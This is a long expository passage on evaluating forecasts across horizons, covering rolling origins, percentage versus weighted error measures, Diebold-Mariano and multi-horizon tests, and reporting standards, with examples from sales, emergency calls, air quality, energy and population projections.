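In *Forecasting Revenue with Its Customer-Base Drivers*, Kim, McCarthy and Lee (2026) tested their models from a single forecast origin. They used card transactions to forecast the weekly sales of 966 companies from the end of March 2019 to February 2020, and scored the forecasts by sMAPE. For later weeks, their model used its own earlier forecasts as inputs, so no sales figures from the test period could leak into the forecasts.

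When all forecasts are made from one origin, each horizon corresponds to one date. Every forecast for December 2019 in this test was made about nine months ahead, and every forecast for April was within the first month. If the December errors were larger, a reader couldn't tell whether the cause was the longer horizon or the difficulty of predicting Christmas sales. Averaging over 966 companies reduces the effect of chance events at individual firms, but not the effect of a mild winter or a recession that hits most of them. Using a single origin is less work because the researchers don't have to refit every model each month.

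Rolling origins separate the horizon from the date by testing each horizon on many dates. For monthly forecasts up to six months ahead, the procedure is:

1. Choose a first origin with enough earlier data to fit the method.
2. Fit the method using only data up to that origin. This includes any preparation of the data, such as rescaling it or filling gaps.
3. Forecast each of the next six months, and store every forecast with its origin and the month it predicts.
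4. Move the origin forward by one month and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the data run out.
5. Compare the forecasts with the actuals, group the errors by horizon and average each group.

A test period of $N$ months gives $N$ errors at one month ahead but only $N-h+1$ at $h$ months ahead, so the backtest with 48 months of history had twelve one-month errors and seven six-month errors for each product. The two groups also cover different dates, because there are no six-month forecasts for the first five months of the test period.

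Long-range errors also overlap. In a random walk, a six-month forecast made at the end of January misses by the sum of the changes from February to July, and one made at the end of February misses by the sum of the changes from March to August. These two errors share five of their six monthly changes, so their correlation is 5/6. If the changes are normally distributed, the average size of seven such errors is only about as precise as an average of two independent ones. The twelve one-month errors share no changes, so there is far less evidence for the six-month figure than the counts of twelve and seven suggest.

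The number of cases available for measuring error can fall quickly as the horizon lengthens. In *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, Katz (2026) forecasts compositional series, which are sets of shares that add up to one. The shares describe how far in advance Airbnb's customers booked, in ten groups from the same month to nine or more months ahead. Katz used seven monthly origins from July 2020 to January 2021 in each of four world regions, which gave 28 cases at one month, 20 at three months and 8 at six months.

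The eight six-month cases come from two origins, so they test forecasts for only two months, December 2020 and January 2021. They also aren't independent, because the pandemic disrupted travel in all four regions. Katz compared three models: one that ignored the disruption, one that treated it as an immediate shift in the shares, and one that treated it as a gradual shift. The table gives the models' average errors as Aitchison distances, which compare sets of shares through the logarithms of their ratios.

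| Horizon | Cases | Ignores the disruption | Immediate shift | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28 | 1.209 | 0.932 | 0.921 |
| 3 months | 20 | 1.196 | 0.910 | 0.947 |
| 6 months | 8 | 1.067 | 0.664 | 0.768 |

All three models have their smallest error at six months, where in theory it should be largest. This is probably because the six-month forecasts were for dates when, as Katz says, most of the shift was over. Comparing one-month and six-month forecasts for the same two months would be a fairer test of the horizon, but it would mean discarding 20 of the 28 one-month cases.

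The ranking also changes with the horizon. The gradual model was slightly better at one month, and the immediate model was better at three and six. By mean absolute error, however, the gradual model was still better at three months (0.0184 against 0.0205) and worse only at six (0.0204 against 0.0148). The horizon at which a user should switch models therefore depends on the measure. The six-month result also depends on two unusual months.

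### Rankings that cross within a week

A larger test on emergency calls shows a clearer change in ranking. Fass and Ziou (2026), in *Daily Emergency Call Volume Forecasting using Univariate and Multivariate TimeGPT*, forecast the daily number of calls to a dispatch centre in Quebec, which averaged 273. They fitted and tuned the methods on data from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on 2017, up to seven days ahead. The methods included:

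- SARIMAX, a classical method that combines recent values, a weekly pattern and explanatory variables
- Poisson and negative binomial regression, two regression methods designed for counts
- TimeGPT, a foundation model

Each method made one set of forecasts from past calls alone and another that also used explanatory variables such as weather, population and unemployment.

| Method | Calls only, day 1 | Calls only, day 7 | With other variables, day 1 | With other variables, day 7 |
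|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMAX | 6.25% | 8.07% | 6.73% | 9.00% |
| Count regressions | 8.33% | 9.40% | 7.54% | Under 7.8% |
| TimeGPT | 8.47% | 8.66% | 8.0–8.2% | 8.0–8.2% |

When the models used the other variables as well as past calls, SARIMAX was the most accurate method on day one, but by day seven both count regressions and TimeGPT were more accurate. Over the whole week, SARIMAX had a MAPE of 8.20%, compared with 7.57% for the count regressions. A dispatcher who chose a count regression based on the weekly figure would get worse forecasts for the next day. With past calls alone, SARIMAX was the most accurate on all seven days.

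Going by the table, SARIMAX without the extra variables suits tomorrow's staffing, and a count regression with them suits next week's. The evidence for the second choice is weaker. On day seven, the count regressions beat the simpler SARIMAX by only about 0.3 percentage points, and their largest miss over the week, about 129 calls, was bigger than that of SARIMAX or TimeGPT. With several methods and seven horizons, a few small leads will arise by chance, which is why some statistical tests cover all horizons jointly.

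The count regressions' accuracy may also be steady partly because they use information a dispatcher wouldn't have. Fass and Ziou's formula includes the explanatory variables for the day being forecast, and their weather data are observations. A dispatcher looking seven days ahead would have only a weather forecast, which is less accurate at longer horizons. The comparison also leaves out 76 holidays, when call numbers were higher and more variable, so the published errors apply to ordinary days.

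### When rolling origins overturn a result

Tests from a single origin can also make a method look better than it is. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) compares forecasts of the concentration of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, at a monitoring station in Elche, Spain. It tests two methods against persistence, a naive forecast that repeats the latest reading. They are XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and SARIMA, which is SARIMAX without explanatory variables.

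Instead of MAPE, they used the root mean squared error (RMSE) and expressed it as skill relative to persistence:

$$\text{Skill}(h) = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{method}}(h)}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{persistence}}(h)}$$

A skill of 0.2 means the method's error is 20% smaller than persistence's, and a negative skill means the method's error is larger.

XGBoost, fitted once on data from 2017 to 2022 and tested on 325 days in 2023, had skill between 0.231 and 0.299 at every horizon from one to seven days. It was then tested with rolling origins and refitted each month from 2020 to 2023, which gave 47 monthly tests. Its average skill in these tests was −0.192 at one day, close to zero at two to four days, and between 0.067 and 0.137 at five to seven days. At one day, it failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 months. SARIMA had positive average skill at every horizon, from 0.027 at one day to 0.203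 at six, and beat XGBoost at all of them.

García Crespi and colleagues call this a reversal of the ranking, but they show only that XGBoost went from beating persistence at every horizon to losing to it at one day ahead. They give no result for SARIMA on the 2023 test, so we can't tell whether XGBoost ever beat it. The two tests also differ in their data, not just their origins. The rolling test includes the pandemic years, and its first models had only three years of training data, with readings for about half the days in the first year. Reporting the rolling results for 2023 alone would show how much of the change came from the years tested.

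SARIMA's skill grows with the horizon, which can happen without its forecasts improving, because persistence gets worse as the latest reading becomes less relevant. If readings a week apart were unrelated, the RMSE of persistence would be $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of the readings. Forecasting the long-run average every day would have an RMSE of one standard deviation, and so a skill of $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.29. SARIMA's skill at seven days was 0.192, so a constant forecast might have done as well or better. García Crespi and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal or long-run averages may be stronger baselines at longer horizons.

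They also summarise each method by its "predictability horizon", the longest horizon at which it has positive skill. XGBoost's is seven days in both tests, the same as SARIMA's, even though XGBoost did worse than persistence one day ahead in the rolling test. They therefore advise reading the predictability horizon together with the skill at every horizon.

### A backtest with one test year

The forecast of how many AI models will exceed compute thresholds has been tested much less. Epoch AI tested its method by making one forecast for 2024 from data up to 2022 and another from data up to 2019. Both predicted how many new models would exceed each of four training compute thresholds. The two-year forecast was off by 5 models on average across the thresholds, and the five-year forecast by 8.5.

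Stating the error as a number of models avoids the trouble that percentages have with small counts. If a forecaster expected seven models above a high threshold and two appeared, the percentage error would be 250%, but a regulator would just have five fewer models to review than planned. However, an error of five models would be minor if 50 had appeared, and an average over four thresholds doesn't show where the misses occurred. Publishing the forecast and actual count for each threshold next to the average would solve both problems.

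The backtest is weak evidence of accuracy at either horizon, because each horizon has only one origin and both share the same test year, 2024. If 2024 was unusually easy or hard to forecast, both results reflect that. The four thresholds overlap, so they aren't four separate tests.

Using the same test year makes the two horizons easier to compare, because the difference between 5 and 8.5 can't come from the years forecast. It could still come from the cut-off dates. As Epoch AI notes, 2019 was before large language models like GPT-3, so the extra error may come from a change in the field that would not have affected a five-year forecast made at another time. Adding earlier cut-off dates would help little, because very few models exceeded such thresholds before 2020.

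The backtest also covers only part of the projection for 2030. Epoch AI tested a simpler version that extended the past trend in training compute, whereas the full model derives future compute from investment, hardware prices and the length of training runs. The backtest also counts new models in one year, while the projection of over 200 models is a running total. If the forecasts were five models too low every year for five years, the total would be 25 too low. Epoch AI concludes that the results give "some assurance" that its projections are roughly right, though they directly show only that a simple trend did not fail badly for 2024.

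### Energy projections over 15 years

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has a much longer record. It regularly publishes long-term projections of the country's energy use, production and prices, and later compares them with what happened. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) covers editions from 1994 onwards and reports average absolute percentage errors of 9.2% for total energy consumption, 7.4% for electricity sales and about 46% for the price of imported crude oil.

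Those averages pool all horizons, so they depend on the mix of short and long horizons. EIA's *AEO Retrospective Review* of its projections up to 2011 gave an average error of 5.2% for petroleum consumption, while the 2022 review gave 10.5%. The increase doesn't show that newer projections were worse, because by 2022 the agency could also score old editions at much longer horizons, including the 1998 edition's projections for 2020.

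The 2022 review also breaks the errors down by horizon, but reports them as standard deviations. Horizon 0 is the first year that an edition projects. The agency uses log errors for prices.

| Quantity | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 0.9% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| Electricity sales | 0.8% | 4.6% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Coal consumption | 2.1% | 21.4% | 41.3% | 61.6% |
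| Solar generation | 14.2% | 11.8% | 6.0% | – |
| Crude oil price (log error) | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The values in the first three rows rise with the horizon, as expected, although the errors for total energy stop rising after ten years. The last two rows are misleading unless the reader remembers that a standard deviation measures how much errors differ from one another. If every projection were 50% too low, the standard deviation would be zero.

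Solar generation is the extreme case, with a standard deviation that falls to 0.2% at 14 years. The review scores solar projections only from the 2007 edition onwards, so just two editions were old enough to have a 14-year error, and they happened to miss by almost the same percentage. The low standard deviation does not mean the projections were accurate. Over all horizons, they were off by 46.2% on average, and about 80% of them were too low.

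The oil price has a similar problem. At nine years, the 1994 edition was 15% too high and the 2000 edition 72% too low, so the errors were widely spread. At 15 years, most editions had projected cheap oil for years when it was expensive. The 1994 edition was 59% too low and the 1998 edition 72% too low, so the spread was smaller because the errors were in the same direction. A table of mean absolute and mean signed errors by horizon would distinguish these cases, especially if it also gave the number of projections each average used.

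Percentage errors also fail for net imports, which can be close to zero or negative. The average error for petroleum net imports was 9.9% in the earlier review and 487.5% in the 2022 one. The projections missed the growth of US oil production, a serious error, but the percentage became so large because the United States was turning from a net importer into a net exporter.

Some of the long-range error comes from the design of the projections. The main projection assumes that current laws stay the same and tax credits expire on schedule. Congress repeatedly extended the credits for wind and solar power, so the projections for both were too low, and a longer horizon leaves more time for such changes. EIA says the projections describe what would happen under its assumptions, not what will happen, but a company that uses them as forecasts still has to plan for the full error.

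The latest review, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), replaces the tables of percentage errors with charts of successive editions' projections against actual figures. It includes a data file covering most of the agency's scenarios since 2005. The charts make persistent errors, such as the overestimates of coal use, easy to see, but readers who want the error at ten years now have to calculate it themselves.

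### Population projections by horizon and size of place

Demographers break their errors down by type of place as well as by horizon. Tayman, Smith and Rayer (2011) say studies have repeatedly found smaller errors for places with large populations and larger errors for places that are growing or shrinking fast. They regard these patterns as general characteristics of population forecasts. A new housing estate for 500 people adds 10% to a town of 5,000 but only 0.1% to a city of 500,000. Fast growth is hard to project for another ten years because it may slow or stop.

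The direction of the errors has little or no connection with a place's size, according to Tayman and colleagues, but projections tend to be too high for places that have been growing fast. Averaging the errors over all places would hide this, because projections that are too high in growing counties can offset those that are too low in shrinking ones.

A MAPE for ten-year projections depends on how many small and fast-changing places it includes, so Rayer (2008) reports errors for common horizons, first for all counties and then by population size and growth. An official in a small, fast-growing county can look up the error for similar places. Rayer also cites a review by Smith, Tayman and Swanson, who list other criteria for judging a projection, including its cost and whether it provides the necessary detail.

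Figures from Sweden show how errors grow over time. Nordregio's *Navigating demographic uncertainty* (2025) examined projections that 26 municipalities made between 2010 and 2022.

| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 1.79% | 3.29% |
| Mean signed percentage error | 0.28% | −2.17% |

At five years, overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. At ten years, the projections were too low on average, if Nordregio subtracts the actual population from the projected one, as is usual. The average signed error at ten years was about two-thirds the size of the MAPE, so much of the error was in one direction. However, only the earliest projections were old enough for a ten-year test, so the two columns describe partly different sets of forecasts.

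These errors are small compared with those for energy prices or emergency calls, partly because most of the people in a ten-year projection already live in the municipality when the forecaster makes it. If a town grows from 100,000 people to 110,000, a projection of 106,400 is only 3.3% too low but misses more than a third of the growth. Projections for newborns lack this advantage because none of the children are alive when the forecaster makes them, and Nordregio found notably higher errors for this group. A council deciding how many nursery places to build needs the error for that age group at the horizon when the nursery would open.

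## Comparing forecasts and reporting the result

Reporting the worst case and a breakdown by horizon adds detail to an average, but if every figure is calculated by dividing the error by the actual value, they can all make the same poor forecast look good.

### A comparison with the wrong winner

Suppose a shop sells one product slowly and another quickly. At the end of June, forecasters A and B each predict the sales of both products one, two and three months ahead.

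| Product | Horizon | Actual | A's forecast | A's APE | B's forecast | B's APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 month | 2 | 3 | 50% | 2 | 0% |
| Slow | 2 months | 3 | 4 | 33.3% | 3 | 0% |
| Slow | 3 months | 5 | 7 | 40% | 4 | 20% |
| Fast | 1 month | 100 | 98 | 2% | 85 | 15% |
| Fast | 2 months | 150 | 145 | 3.3% | 120 | 20% |
| Fast | 3 months | 220 | 210 | 4.5% | 165 | 25% |

Forecaster B has a lower average, median and worst-case error than Forecaster A, but missed by 101 units in total, compared with 21 for A.

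| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| Median APE | 18.9% | 17.5% |
| Maximum APE | 50% | 25% |
| Total absolute error | 21 units | 101 units |
| WAPE | 4.4% | 21.0% |

B's lead comes from the slow product, which makes up only 10 of the 480 units sold but three of the six cases. A's one-unit error on sales of two has an APE of 50%, while B's 55-unit error on sales of 220 has an APE of 25%. B's forecasts are also never too high, and MAPE tends to favour low forecasts.

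A breakdown by horizon doesn't help if it uses the same measure.

| Horizon | A's MAPE | B's MAPE | A's WAPE | B's WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 26.0% | 7.5% | 2.9% | 14.7% |
| 2 months | 18.3% | 10.0% | 3.9% | 19.6% |
| 3 months | 22.3% | 22.5% | 5.3% | 24.9% |

B has a much lower MAPE than A at one and two months and nearly the same MAPE at three, but A has a much lower WAPE at every horizon. Adding more columns of percentages would repeat the problem, because each would still count one unit of the slow product as heavily as 50 units of the fast one. A breakdown by product is more useful, because it at least shows that each forecaster is better at one product. A has a MAPE of 41.1% on the slow product and 3.3% on the fast one, while B has 6.7% and 20.0%. To choose between them, the shop still has to know what the errors cost.

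B could be the right choice if the slow product is expensive enough. A missed 4 slow units and 17 fast ones, and B missed 1 slow unit and 100 fast ones. If an error of one slow unit costs $c$ times as much as an error of one fast unit, A's errors cost $4c + 17$ and B's cost $c + 100$, so B is cheaper only if $c$ is above about 28. That might be true of a shop that sells pianos and sheet music, but a shop with two brands of soap should prefer A.

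### Conditions of a fair comparison

The comparison of A and B is fair apart from the choice of measure, because both forecast the same sales from the same date. Published comparisons often don't meet one of these conditions.

Both forecasters have to predict the same target. The two COVID-19 evaluations can't be compared directly because one covers cumulative deaths and the other new cases. The forecast origin matters just as much. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2024) estimates how uncertain German growth forecasts are at different times of year. In mid-September, the range with an 80% chance of containing actual growth extends about 0.35 percentage points either side of the forecast for the current year and about 2 points either side for the following year. A forecaster who publishes a few months later than a rival can therefore look much more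 skilful without understanding the economy any better.

Both methods should also use only information available at the origin, which excludes later revisions to the data. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a design for a drug-sales forecasting system, applies the same rule to plans. A forecast made in April may use the company's plan to run a promotion in June, but not how long the promotion actually lasted. Kazemzadeh and Naderi also warn that if a method predicts 30 days one at a time, giving it the actual sales from day 1 before it predicts day 2 turns the test into 30 one-day forecasts.

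How the methods are trained can also decide the result. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that rank methods by mean absolute error after fitting their own method to minimise absolute error and every rival to minimise squared error. The new method then forecasts the median, which minimises expected absolute error, while the rivals forecast the mean.

Every comparison needs a naive benchmark. If the last observed sales were 2 and 80 units, a forecast that repeats them has a WAPE of 48.8% and a MAPE of 37.3%, so both A and B beat this benchmark. For a random walk, no method can beat the naive forecast except by luck. Hewamalage and colleagues add that a plot is a poor substitute for this check, since a forecast that copies the previous value looks close to the actual series when plotted beside it.

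*Technology-Enabled Fuel Supply Chain Resilience* (Loutis and Aïmeur, 2026) shows why the benchmark is worth reporting even when the result is disappointing. It compares nine methods of forecasting fuel demand with the previous year's mean, using the same rolling origins. For weekly national demand in the United States, the selected forecasts did not significantly outperform that mean. A table of only the nine methods would still have ranked one of them first, without showing this.

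An evaluation needs a published rule for missing forecasts. If B had left out its worst miss, the three-month forecast for the fast product, its MAPE would have fallen from 13.3% to 11.0% and its WAPE from 21.0% to 17.7%. The evaluator could score both forecasters only on the five cases they share, which is fair on those cases but discards A's good forecast of the hardest one. Alternatively, the evaluator could fill the gap with the naive forecast of 80 units, which would raise B's WAPE to 38.8%. Filling the gap is better for a shop that has to order something every month, because it measures what the shop would have experienced by relying on B. With either rule, the evaluator should publish how many forecasts are missing and which ones. Kazemzadeh and Naderi likewise want failed forecasts to stay visible and any products left out of a total to be disclosed.

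### The Diebold-Mariano test

Even in a fair comparison, one forecast may score better by luck. The usual check is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It uses the loss differential, which is one forecast's penalty minus another's for the same outcome. The null hypothesis is that the expected loss differential is zero, meaning that neither method is better in the long run.

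Suppose a company has an old and a new method and scores both by absolute error. The test then has five steps:

1. For each month $t$, subtract the new method's error from the old method's to get the loss differential $d_t$. A positive value means that the new method did better.
2. Calculate the average differential, $\bar d$.
3. Estimate how much $\bar d$ would vary by chance, allowing for correlation between neighbouring months.
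4. Divide $\bar d$ by that standard error.
5. Compare the result with a standard normal curve. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time if the methods were equally good.

For forecasts $h$ months ahead and $n$ differentials, the statistic is

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k\right)}}$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differentials and $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differentials $k$ months apart. The sum stops at $h-1$ because the errors of good forecasts made $h$ months ahead can be correlated only when they are less than $h$ months apart.

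Over twelve months, suppose the differentials are 3, 5, 2, 6, 5, 3, −2, −4, 0, 3, −1 and 4 units. The new method is better by 2 units on average, and the variance is 8.83. If these are one-month-ahead forecasts, the standard error is $\sqrt{8.83/12}$, or 0.86, and the statistic is 2.33. The company would reject the hypothesis that the methods are equally good, with a p-value of about 2%. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the hypothesis is true.)

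If the same numbers come from two-month-ahead forecasts, the formula includes the covariance between neighbouring months, which is 3.25. The standard error rises to 1.13 and the statistic falls to 1.77, with a p-value of about 8%. Because good and bad months came in runs, the twelve months provide less evidence than twelve independent cases would.

Twelve cases are few for a test that relies on a normal curve, and analysts have proposed many ways to estimate the standard error. Krüger and Plett tried four of them on the same data. They had built prediction intervals for US growth and inflation from past forecast errors, and compared them with intervals from a survey of professional forecasters. The loss differentials, averaged over eight horizons, covered 33 years. For inflation, all four versions of the test gave p-values below 0.5% in favour of the new intervals. For growth, three versions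 gave between 4.7% and 5.5%, and the fourth gave 19.2%. Krüger and Plett say it is not obvious which version suits their data best. The inflation result is convincing, but the growth result depends on which version is used. An analyst should choose the version before seeing the p-values and name it in the report.

A significant difference may still be too small to matter. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that with a very large number of series, even slight differences between methods become significant. A test result also applies only to the chosen penalty. If A and B kept forecasting as they did in the example for several years, a test would find B significantly better on percentage errors but A significantly better on absolute errors. Six cases from one origin are too few for either test.

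### When a few huge errors undermine the test

The normal curve in step 5 comes from the central limit theorem, which in its usual form requires the loss differentials to have a finite variance. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) examines cases where the variance is not finite. In its simulations, a test that should have rejected a true hypothesis 5% of the time did so up to 70% of the time, however large the sample was.

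For a simpler example, suppose a new method is better than the old one by 1 point in 99% of months and worse by 99 points in the other 1%, so the two are equally good on average. In a sample of 50 months, there is a 60% chance that none of the bad months occurs. The new method is then better every month by about the same amount, so the standard error is tiny and the difference is statistically significant. A few thousand months of data would correct this mistake. If the variance is infinite, more data doesn't solve the problem, because a longer sample keeps bringing in larger extremes.

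Statisticians describe such tails by an index $\kappa$: the chance of a value larger than $x$ falls roughly in proportion to $x^{-\kappa}$. The mean is finite if $\kappa$ is above 1 and the variance is finite if $\kappa$ is above 2. Frederiksen and colleagues work with financial data, but percentage errors can have heavy tails for a different reason, which is division by small actual values. When the actual $y$ is tiny, the APE is close to the forecast divided by $y$. If the probability density of $y$ near zero is proportional to $y^{a-1}$, the chance that $1/y$ exceeds $x$ is

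$$P\left(y < \frac{1}{x}\right) \propto \int_0^{1/x} y^{a-1}\,dy \propto x^{-a}$$

so the APE has a tail index of $a$. If sales follow a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 1.5, for example, $a$ is 1.5. The expected APE is then finite, so a comparison of MAPEs makes sense in principle, but its variance is infinite and the ordinary test is unreliable. In Gneiting's simulation with the optimist and the pessimist, $a$ was 0.5, so even the expected APE was infinite. Frederiksen and colleagues show that when the expected differential doesn't exist, the usual statistic cannot reliably detect the problem in any amount of data.

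Counts of whole items are safer because the smallest positive actual is 1, which limits the APE of a given forecast. But the largest percentages can still dominate a short test, just as they dominate a MAPE. Squaring the errors makes heavy tails worse because it halves the tail index. Errors with a tail index of 3 have finite variance, but their squares have a tail index of 1.5 and therefore infinite variance.

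Frederiksen and colleagues recommend taking the critical values from the data instead of the normal curve. Their method, subsampling, calculates the test statistic on many shorter stretches of the series and uses the spread of those results to judge the statistic from the full series. The analyst doesn't need to know the tail index or whether the variance is finite.

They applied it to forecasts of the risk of large losses on emerging-market currencies. Under the standard test, a GARCH model, in which the volatility of a price depends on its recent movements, was significantly better than each of nine competitors. With subsampling, they could no longer conclude that the simplest competitors, which estimate risk directly from a recent window of data, were worse than any of the more sophisticated models. A bank that relied on the standard test might have paid for a complicated model without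 good evidence that it was better.

### Better at every horizon or better on average

Forecasters often repeat the Diebold-Mariano test at each horizon and print a table of p-values. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 64%.

Quaedvlieg (2021), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, proposes testing all the horizons together, and distinguishes two claims that a forecaster might want to make. Write $\mu_h$ for the expected loss differential at horizon $h$, where a positive value favours the new method. The new method is uniformly better if

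$$\min_h \mu_h > 0$$

which means that it is better at every horizon. It is better on average if

$$\sum_h w_h\mu_h > 0$$

for weights $w_h$ that add up to one. A method that is uniformly better is also better on average, but a method can be better on average and still lose at some horizons.

In the samples for A and B, B has the lower MAPE at one and two months but not at three, so it is better on average, though not uniformly. If the one- and two-month horizons have equal weight, B keeps the lower average MAPE unless the three-month horizon has about 98% of the total weight. A has the lower absolute error at all three horizons. With real data, either claim would need a test.

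The right claim depends on how people use the forecasts. A central bank that looks at the whole path of inflation over two years may accept a slightly worse forecast at five months in exchange for better ones at other horizons. The bank then has to decide how much weight to give each horizon. A shop that always orders three months ahead needs only the ordinary test at three months.

Quaedvlieg uses the earnings of US production workers to show the problem with testing each horizon separately. He compares direct forecasts, which use a separate model for each horizon, with iterated forecasts, which apply a one-month model repeatedly. Over horizons from 2 to 24 months, most of the statistics favour the direct forecasts, but only six are significant, and another six favour the iterated forecasts. He attributes such inconsistent results mostly to sampling error, which can make even the true model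 lose at some horizons.

*Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited* (Monschang, Trede and Wilfling, 2023) argues that Quaedvlieg's test for uniform superiority has a flaw. The test compares the smallest Diebold-Mariano statistic over all horizons with a critical value, which Quaedvlieg calculates as if the methods were equally good at every horizon. But a method that is better at nine horizons and only ties at the tenth is not uniformly better, and it often passes the test anyway.

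Suppose the test covers ten independent horizons. If the methods tie at all ten, the smallest statistic exceeds −0.65 only 5% of the time, so −0.65 becomes the critical value. If the new method is instead far better at nine horizons and ties at one, the smallest statistic is almost always the one from the tied horizon. It exceeds −0.65 about 74% of the time, and the test then wrongly declares the new method better at every horizon. This can happen even when the new method did slightly worse at the tied horizon in the sample. Real horizons are correlated, which reduces the error, but Monschang and colleagues found in simulations that the test still wrongly declared superiority far more than 5% of the time, and more often as they added horizons.

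Monschang and colleagues correct the test by requiring the smallest statistic to exceed 1.645, the ordinary one-sided critical value of a normal curve at the 5% level. The new method must therefore be significantly better at every horizon separately. This requires no adjustment for the number of tests, because adding horizons only makes the standard harder to meet. Claiming that a method is better at one or more horizons does require an adjustment, since the chance of a lucky result grows with the number of horizons tested. Monschang and colleagues conclude that Quaedvlieg's published results on uniform superiority are invalid, but their criticism doesn't apply to his test of average superiority.

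Holm's method is a common adjustment for a set of separate claims, and Loutis and Aïmeur use it for their fuel forecasts. With nine comparisons at the 5% level, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/9, or 0.56%, the next below 0.05/8, and so on until one misses its threshold.

Pooling dates can also hide a reversal. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) forecasts British inflation from the price changes of individual products. A simple benchmark that used only past inflation was better at every horizon before 2020, but the forecast from individual prices was better at nearly every horizon afterwards, when inflation became volatile. A test on the average over all years would miss this change. But a researcher who picks out a good period and then runs an ordinary test on it will find too many false successes. Chen and colleagues therefore developed a test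 that finds the strongest result across every sufficiently long period and every horizon, then compares it with the strongest result that such a search would find by chance.

### Confidence bands over several horizons

A p-value doesn't measure the size of an improvement. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, prefer to report a method's skill score relative to a benchmark, with an uncertainty range. A skill score of 10% may justify replacing a planning system, while a score of 1% may not, even if both are statistically significant.

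Ordinary 90% confidence intervals are too narrow when a reader looks at many of them together. With ten independent horizons, there is only a 35% chance that all ten intervals contain the true skill. Pohle and colleagues instead construct a simultaneous band, wide enough to contain the true skill at all horizons together with 90% probability. The band can also cover several methods, variables or places.

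They calculate the band by the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Calculate the skill score at each horizon.
2. Build a new sample of the same length by drawing blocks of consecutive dates at random, with replacement. Keep all the penalties for a date together.
3. Recalculate the skill scores, and repeat many times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the recalculated scores at each horizon.
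5. Multiply it by a factor that depends on the number of scores, and draw the band that far above and below each original score.

Drawing blocks instead of single dates preserves the runs of good and bad months that weakened the evidence in the two-month example.

The simplest factor is the Bonferroni factor, which divides the permitted 10% error rate equally among the scores. It is 1.64 for one score, 2.58 for ten, 3.29 for a hundred and 3.89 for a thousand, so the band widens slowly as scores are added. If a method has a skill of 12% at some horizon with a standard deviation of 5 points, its ordinary interval runs from 4% to 20%. As one of ten horizons in a simultaneous band, its interval runs from −1% to 25%, which includes zero, so the improvement can no longer be reported as significant.

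An alternative, the sup-t band, uses the correlation between the scores and can be narrower than the Bonferroni band. It is also more exact in theory. But Pohle and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni band for time series, because estimates of uncertainty tend to be too small when neighbouring dates are correlated, and the Bonferroni band's extra width partly makes up for this.

The first application compares two models of US growth, inflation and interest rates, one with fixed coefficients and one whose coefficients change over time. The second model's distribution forecasts for the three variables together have positive skill at every horizon, starting at 15% for the first quarter and then declining. Allowing for correlation over time roughly doubles the width of the ordinary intervals. The simultaneous bands are considerably wider still, and they support an improvement only for the first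 three quarters.

The second application compares weather forecasts for Europe at 31 horizons, six hours apart. A forecast based on the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted temperature significantly better than the conventional system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts up to about 100 hours ahead, but the conventional system was more accurate beyond 150 hours. A single average over all horizons would have hidden this change, and a plot without bands would not have shown where the lead became uncertain.

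The bands rely on the same central limit theorem as the Diebold-Mariano test. A band around a ratio of two MAPEs is therefore unreliable if actual values near zero give the percentage errors infinite variance.

### What a report should state

The most systematic guidance on reporting comes from epidemiology. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents a checklist called EPIFORGE. A panel of 46 modellers and users of forecasts rated possible items from 1 to 10 over several rounds. The final list has 19 items, which cover reporting rather than forecasting methods. Most of them apply equally well to sales or electricity forecasts.

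A report should begin with the target, including its unit and whether it is a new count or a running total. A sales forecast differs from a demand forecast because a shop with empty shelves can have high demand and no sales. EPIFORGE also requires authors to state whether they made the forecasts in real time or afterwards on past data. If they stored each forecast publicly with a date, readers can check this.

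The report should next state the horizons and the main measure, with a reason for each. A good reason for choosing WAPE is that each surplus or missing unit costs about the same, but "MAPE is standard in the field" is a weak reason for choosing MAPE. Hewamalage and colleagues advise choosing one main measure and using others as checks, because no forecast can be the best on all of them. The report should also give the formula, since some authors use MAPE to mean a median, and WAPE has more than one version.

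The report should state how many actual values were zero and how they were handled. Kazemzadeh and Naderi distinguish a true zero, when the shop was open but nobody bought the product, from a missing value, when the shop was closed or its data never arrived. Treating missing data as zeros would make correct forecasts look too high. EPIFORGE similarly calls for details of how researchers filled gaps in the data and handled outliers.

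Each average in a table should be reported with its number of cases and, if the cases overlap or share an origin, the number of separate origins. EPIFORGE also asks how many models were considered at each stage of testing. The best of 50 models on a test set has probably been lucky, and readers can't allow for that unless they know how many models were tried.

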